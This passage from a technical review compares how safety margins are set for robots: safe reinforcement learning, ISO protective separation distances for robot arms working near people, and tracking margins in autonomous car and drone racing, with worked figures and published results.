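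A proper experiment would also need tasks in which the limit makes no difference to the best policy. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show in simulation that such tasks are easy to find. They trained policies without constraints for a flat three-jointed arm that plays air hockey. The policy that controlled the arm's acceleration broke the limits and performed better as a result, while the one that controlled velocity was safe even without constraints. The arm and the game were the same in both cases, so a designer cannot tell from the task alone whether a policy will operate close to the limits.

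In the same study, an improved safety layer let a simulated KUKA arm learn to hit the puck faster and more accurately. Magliano and colleagues note that the faster motion may cause small violations because the layer's model leaves out motor torques and the low-level controller. If they are right, the arm had previously stayed far enough from its safety limits to keep the model error from causing violations, and the better performance removed that margin.

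To test on hardware whether edge-seeking causes violations, a team could train policies with several back-offs in one simulator and run them all on the same robot, in one task that pushes against the limit and one that does not. If it does, violations should fall as the back-off grows in the first task and stay low at every back-off in the second. The main obstacle is the number of trials. Detecting a difference between violation rates of 8 and 2 per cent, with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level, would take about 200 runs of each policy. The Jackal team ran 500 trials in total, which would be enough to compare two policies.

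## Margins in industrial robots and autonomous racing

Companies that install industrial robots and teams that race autonomous vehicles have to choose a margin without waiting for such an experiment. The companies choose cautiously because their robots work near people. Racing teams lose if they leave too much room, so they look for the smallest margin that still avoids a crash.

### The protective separation distance

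If a robot arm works near people without a fence, a sensor can track the nearest person so the arm can stop before they collide. Engineers call this *speed and separation monitoring*. The distance at which the arm must begin to stop is the *protective separation distance*.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016) published the rule for calculating the separation distance in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO (2025) then moved most of that document into ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot applications, which covers the separation distance in a mandatory annex.

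*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from the 2016 document:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

where

- S_h is how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped;
- S_r is how far the robot moves during its reaction time, before it starts to brake;
- S_s is the robot's stopping distance;
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it;
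- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the person's position and the robot's position.

The person corresponds to the strip of tape in the wall robot example, except that the person moves towards the robot. The first three terms are the stopping distance for a moving boundary, and the last three are a back-off for imperfect sensing.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop. The last three terms add up to 0.32 m.

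| Term | Calculation | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m | 53% |
| Robot's movement before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m | 8% |
| Robot's stopping distance | | 0.15 m | 12% |
| Intrusion and position uncertainty | | 0.32 m | 26% |
| Total | | 1.21 m | |

The person's movement makes up more than half of the distance. The robot's designer cannot control how fast people walk but can shorten the time they have to walk. Each tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm, because both the person and the robot keep moving. If the robot moves at half the speed and brakes equally hard, the total falls to 0.81 m.

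A system can also measure the person's speed instead of assuming 1.6 m/s. Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, describe a system at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that used laser scanners to measure the position and velocity of people near a robot. In the example, the required separation from a person standing still would be only 0.57 m. But that distance is enough only if the person doesn't step forward while the robot reacts and brakes.

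### Reaction times in real work cells

Real systems can react much more slowly than the one in the example. In *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*, Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023) monitored a FANUC robot arm with a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in three dimensions. Each scan took 0.2 seconds, and processing it took another 0.2 seconds. The arm takes 0.512 seconds to stop smoothly from its top speed of 2 m/s with its heaviest load. With these figures and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the formula requires a separation of 2.97 m, although the arm can reach only 1.83 m.

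The team ran its tests under much easier conditions. The arm moved at 0.2 m/s with a load of 0.5 kg, while a person walked towards it at 0.4 m/s, stood in its way or reached towards it. The person stopped as soon as the arm did, and the test passed if more than 20 cm remained between them. Three of the 12 tests failed, though the arm never hit anyone. The paper also cites a case in which a person approached at about 1.6 m/s and only six of ten trials passed.

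In one of the three failures, the system did not detect the person's hands at all, and in another it detected them too late. The team had used the stopping time for a full load at top speed, so the calculated distance was longer than the lightly loaded arm needed. The extra distance did not help when the system failed to detect the hands. The formula's position uncertainty term allows for error in a person's measured position, but no added distance can compensate for a missed detection.

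Engineers handle missed detections through separate standards on the reliability of safety systems. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, note that these standards require designers to use worst-case reaction times and account for hardware faults. They tested four neural networks that find people in camera images, in a setup where a KUKA arm tightened screws on an engine block. To measure the reaction time, they had the robot's controller flash a light bulb in view of the camera and timed how long the arm took to slow down.

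| What the network finds | Longest delay | Distance walked in that time | Largest position error | Average time per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body joints | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
| A box around the person | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 0.77 m | 24.8 s |
| The person's outline | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 0.42 m | 25.6 s |
| Individual body parts | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |

The error column gives the largest error among the three directions. The network with the smallest position error was also the slowest, so using it would require a larger total margin than using the body-joint network. The uncertainty about the robot was much smaller. Its position was off by about 1 cm, and it moved about 5 mm while the software read its joint angles.

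The position errors in the table are less conservative than they look. Bricher and Müller calculated them from the average offset plus only one standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed, about 16 per cent would exceed that value.

### Too cautious and not cautious enough

Bricher and Müller's main criticism of current practice is that it wastes time. With an ordinary safety laser scanner, the job took 27.0 seconds, compared with 22.8 for the best camera methods. They attribute the difference to the scanner's very conservative allowance for intrusion. For light-beam sensors, the usual formula is

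C = 8 × (d − 14)

with C and d in millimetres, where d is the size of the smallest object that the sensor reliably detects. A sensor that detects objects of 30 mm therefore needs an extra 13 cm.

Without any sensor, the arm had to move slowly throughout, and the job took 35.1 seconds. A robot with a working sensor and a larger margin can therefore still be faster than one without monitoring. The comparison covers one person, one task and ten repetitions per method. In these tests, the robot slowed near the person to a speed at which a collision should stay within force limits. It did not stop, so the calculation left out the stopping distance. The camera system is a research prototype without safety certification.

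The rule can also be too lenient. Its walking speeds come from ISO 13855 (ISO, 2010), a standard on where to place safety sensors, which does not cover running, jumping or falling. In the worked example, a person running toward the robot at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m before it stopped, and the robot would move 0.25 m. The total of 1.45 m is more than the 1.21 m between them, so they would collide while the robot was still moving.

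The 2025 standard applies only to workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes healthcare robots and service robots that the public can approach, and it does not cover the hazards of an arm moving around on a mobile platform. It therefore sets no separation distance for a care robot like AIREC. Even in a factory, the distance depends on the whole application and not just the robot, so a new sensor or a heavier load can change it.

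### How far race cars stray from their line

Race cars travel much faster than factory robots, but the edge of a track stays still, unlike a person walking towards a robot. The margin a car needs therefore depends mainly on how closely it can follow its planned path.

*Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes the car that a Technical University of Munich team used to win the first Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League in April 2024. On its fastest pre-qualifying lap, the car reached about 70 m/s (250 km/h) and stayed within 1 m of its planned path in every turn but one.

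Tracking error can grow quickly with speed. *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (2025) reports a run at the Indianapolis Motor Speedway. On the first lap, at 50 m/s, the car's sideways error ranged from 1 m on one side of its line to 0.6 m on the other. On the third lap, at 56 m/s, it ranged from 1.4 m to 0.8 m. The range widened by 38 per cent for a 12 per cent increase in speed, while the tyres were still well below the point at which they start to slide. Two laps are too few to establish a general rule, but they show why a margin measured at one speed may be too small at a slightly higher one.

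In *From Zero to High-Speed Racing* (2025), another full-size car had an error that would be easier to correct, because most of it was a steady offset of about 1 m. At speeds of up to 260 km/h, the car was always between 0.4 and 1.6 m to the same side of its planned line. If the team moved the planned line 1 m in the opposite direction and the offset stayed the same, the car would remain within 0.6 m of the intended line, and the team could cut the margin on that side by a metre.

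### Learning the error from earlier laps

Where the car ran wide at the same place every lap, Hoffmann and colleagues shifted the track edge in the program that plans the racing line. The planner then aimed further inside at that point, and the real car used the track up to its true edge. They also tuned the steering controller to follow the path more closely, because the car's position estimate could drift when a sensor lost or regained a reliable signal. The controller used tube-based predictive control, so a smaller tracking error left more of the tube for that drift.

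The team also kept a margin in acceleration. They divided the track into a grid and scaled the limit on braking and turning separately in each cell. Grip commonly varies by 50 per cent around a racetrack, so a single limit would be too low in some corners and too high in others. The fastest speed through a corner depends on the square root of the permitted sideways acceleration, so holding back 10 per cent of that acceleration lowers cornering speed by only about 5 per cent.

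The team found these numbers by starting below the limit and working up to it. They first tested the anti-lock brakes and traction control, which would correct a sliding tyre, on straights and in turns with large run-off areas. They then raised the permitted acceleration in steps, starting with slow corners and corners where a mistake would do little damage. The steps had to be large enough not to waste track time but small enough not to risk wrecking the car. The team could assign lower grip away from the usual racing line, where they had less data.

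This took a lot of manual work, and the right numbers change as the tyres warm up. *Mission Performance* (2026) describes a car that raised its own pace during the league's second season, in October and November 2025. The car began at limited speed on cooling tyres, then gradually increased its sideways acceleration during the race. It increased combined braking and turning later, with the timing varying between parts of the track. An anomaly during the race made its velocity estimates inaccurate, but the software coped without human intervention.

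In that paper, the car also had to stay at least 3.5 m from the edge of the track on the side where another car was overtaking. This margin makes room for the other car, so we can infer little from it about how much distance a team needs for its own model error.

As with the walking robot, a correction learned from earlier runs may not suit new conditions, and a feedback controller can make an unfamiliar error worse. In *From Zero to High-Speed Racing*, the car drifted off its line because its front tyres were losing grip, and the controller responded by turning the wheel further and further, which adds little turning force once the front tyres are sliding.

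### A racing drone in a virtual tunnel

The boundary for a racing drone is the frame of each gate it flies through. In *MPCC++*, Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) compared several controllers on a seven-gate course at speeds above 80 km/h. An older predictive controller was designed to keep the drone near a planned path at each gate, but had no explicit limit on how far the drone could stray. A reinforcement learning policy was penalised in training for passing far from a gate's centre. The new controller had to keep the drone inside a virtual tunnel that narrowed at each gate.

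| Controller | Success in simulation | Success on the real drone | Average real lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older predictive controller | 97% | 59% | 5.67 s |
| Reinforcement learning policy | 100% | 85% | 5.35 s |
| Tunnel controller | 100% | 100% | 5.41 s |
| Tunnel controller with learned correction | 100% | 100% | 5.38 s |

The simulation column shows results from a simulator whose aerodynamic forces came from real flight data. Even so, the reinforcement learning policy, which never failed in simulation, failed in 15 per cent of real attempts. Cameras tracked the drone to within millimetres and the team knew where the gates were, so position error can explain little of the difference. The more likely causes are errors in the simulated aerodynamic forces and delays in carrying out commands.

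The policy that failed more often also tended to fly closer to the centre of the gates, while the tunnel controller passed nearer their corners, so planned clearance alone does not explain the crashes. The tunnel controller recalculated its path a hundred times a second to stay within an explicit limit, which may have mattered more than flying slightly closer to the centre.

The learned correction was a simple formula for air resistance and other forces, fitted to earlier flights on the same course. In simulation it cut the average lap by 0.18 seconds, but on the real drone it saved only 0.03 seconds, much less than the variation between laps. The drone completed every real test with or without the correction, so the tunnel contributed more to safety than the correction did.

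On the real drone, Krinner and colleagues replaced the tunnel's hard walls with a steep penalty, because a small model error near a wall could leave the planner with no valid path. If distances are in metres, the penalty almost disappears 5 cm inside the wall, so a useful back-off has to come from making the tunnel narrower than the gate. The team recommends starting with a narrow tunnel and gradually widening it to gain speed, which does not require retraining. In the SPiDR experiments, As and colleagues similarly lowered their race car's caution in steps.

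The paper does not give the tunnel's width in metres or crash rates at different widths. It compares controllers, so it does not show how many crashes an extra 5 cm would prevent. The perfect record comes from only ten test flights of three laps each, so the true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent, as in the ten Go2 trials.

### Crashes and missing counts

Races test combinations of errors that most laboratory trials leave out. The Munich car had to cope with cold tyres, engine vibration, gaps in satellite coverage and other teams' cars all at once. In its one reported race crash, the software predicted that the car in front would head for the inside of a corner and planned to follow it through. The other car braked earlier than expected, and the two collided.

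No margin at the edge of the track would have prevented that crash. The team had also practised overtaking in simulations where every car ran the team's own software. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that this risks fitting the car's behaviour to opponents that drive the same way it does. They suggest that teams share a simulator so that each can practise against software it did not write.

Too little has been published to estimate a crash rate for autonomous racing. Teams have good reason to write about the races they win, and a fastest lap is by definition one that went well. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that accidents cost money and strain the car's parts, but they do not state how many occurred in two months of testing. They also give no fixed distance from the track edge. If they published the planned clearance for every corner and lap, and every contact and spin, other engineers could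 work out how quickly crashes increase as the margin shrinks.
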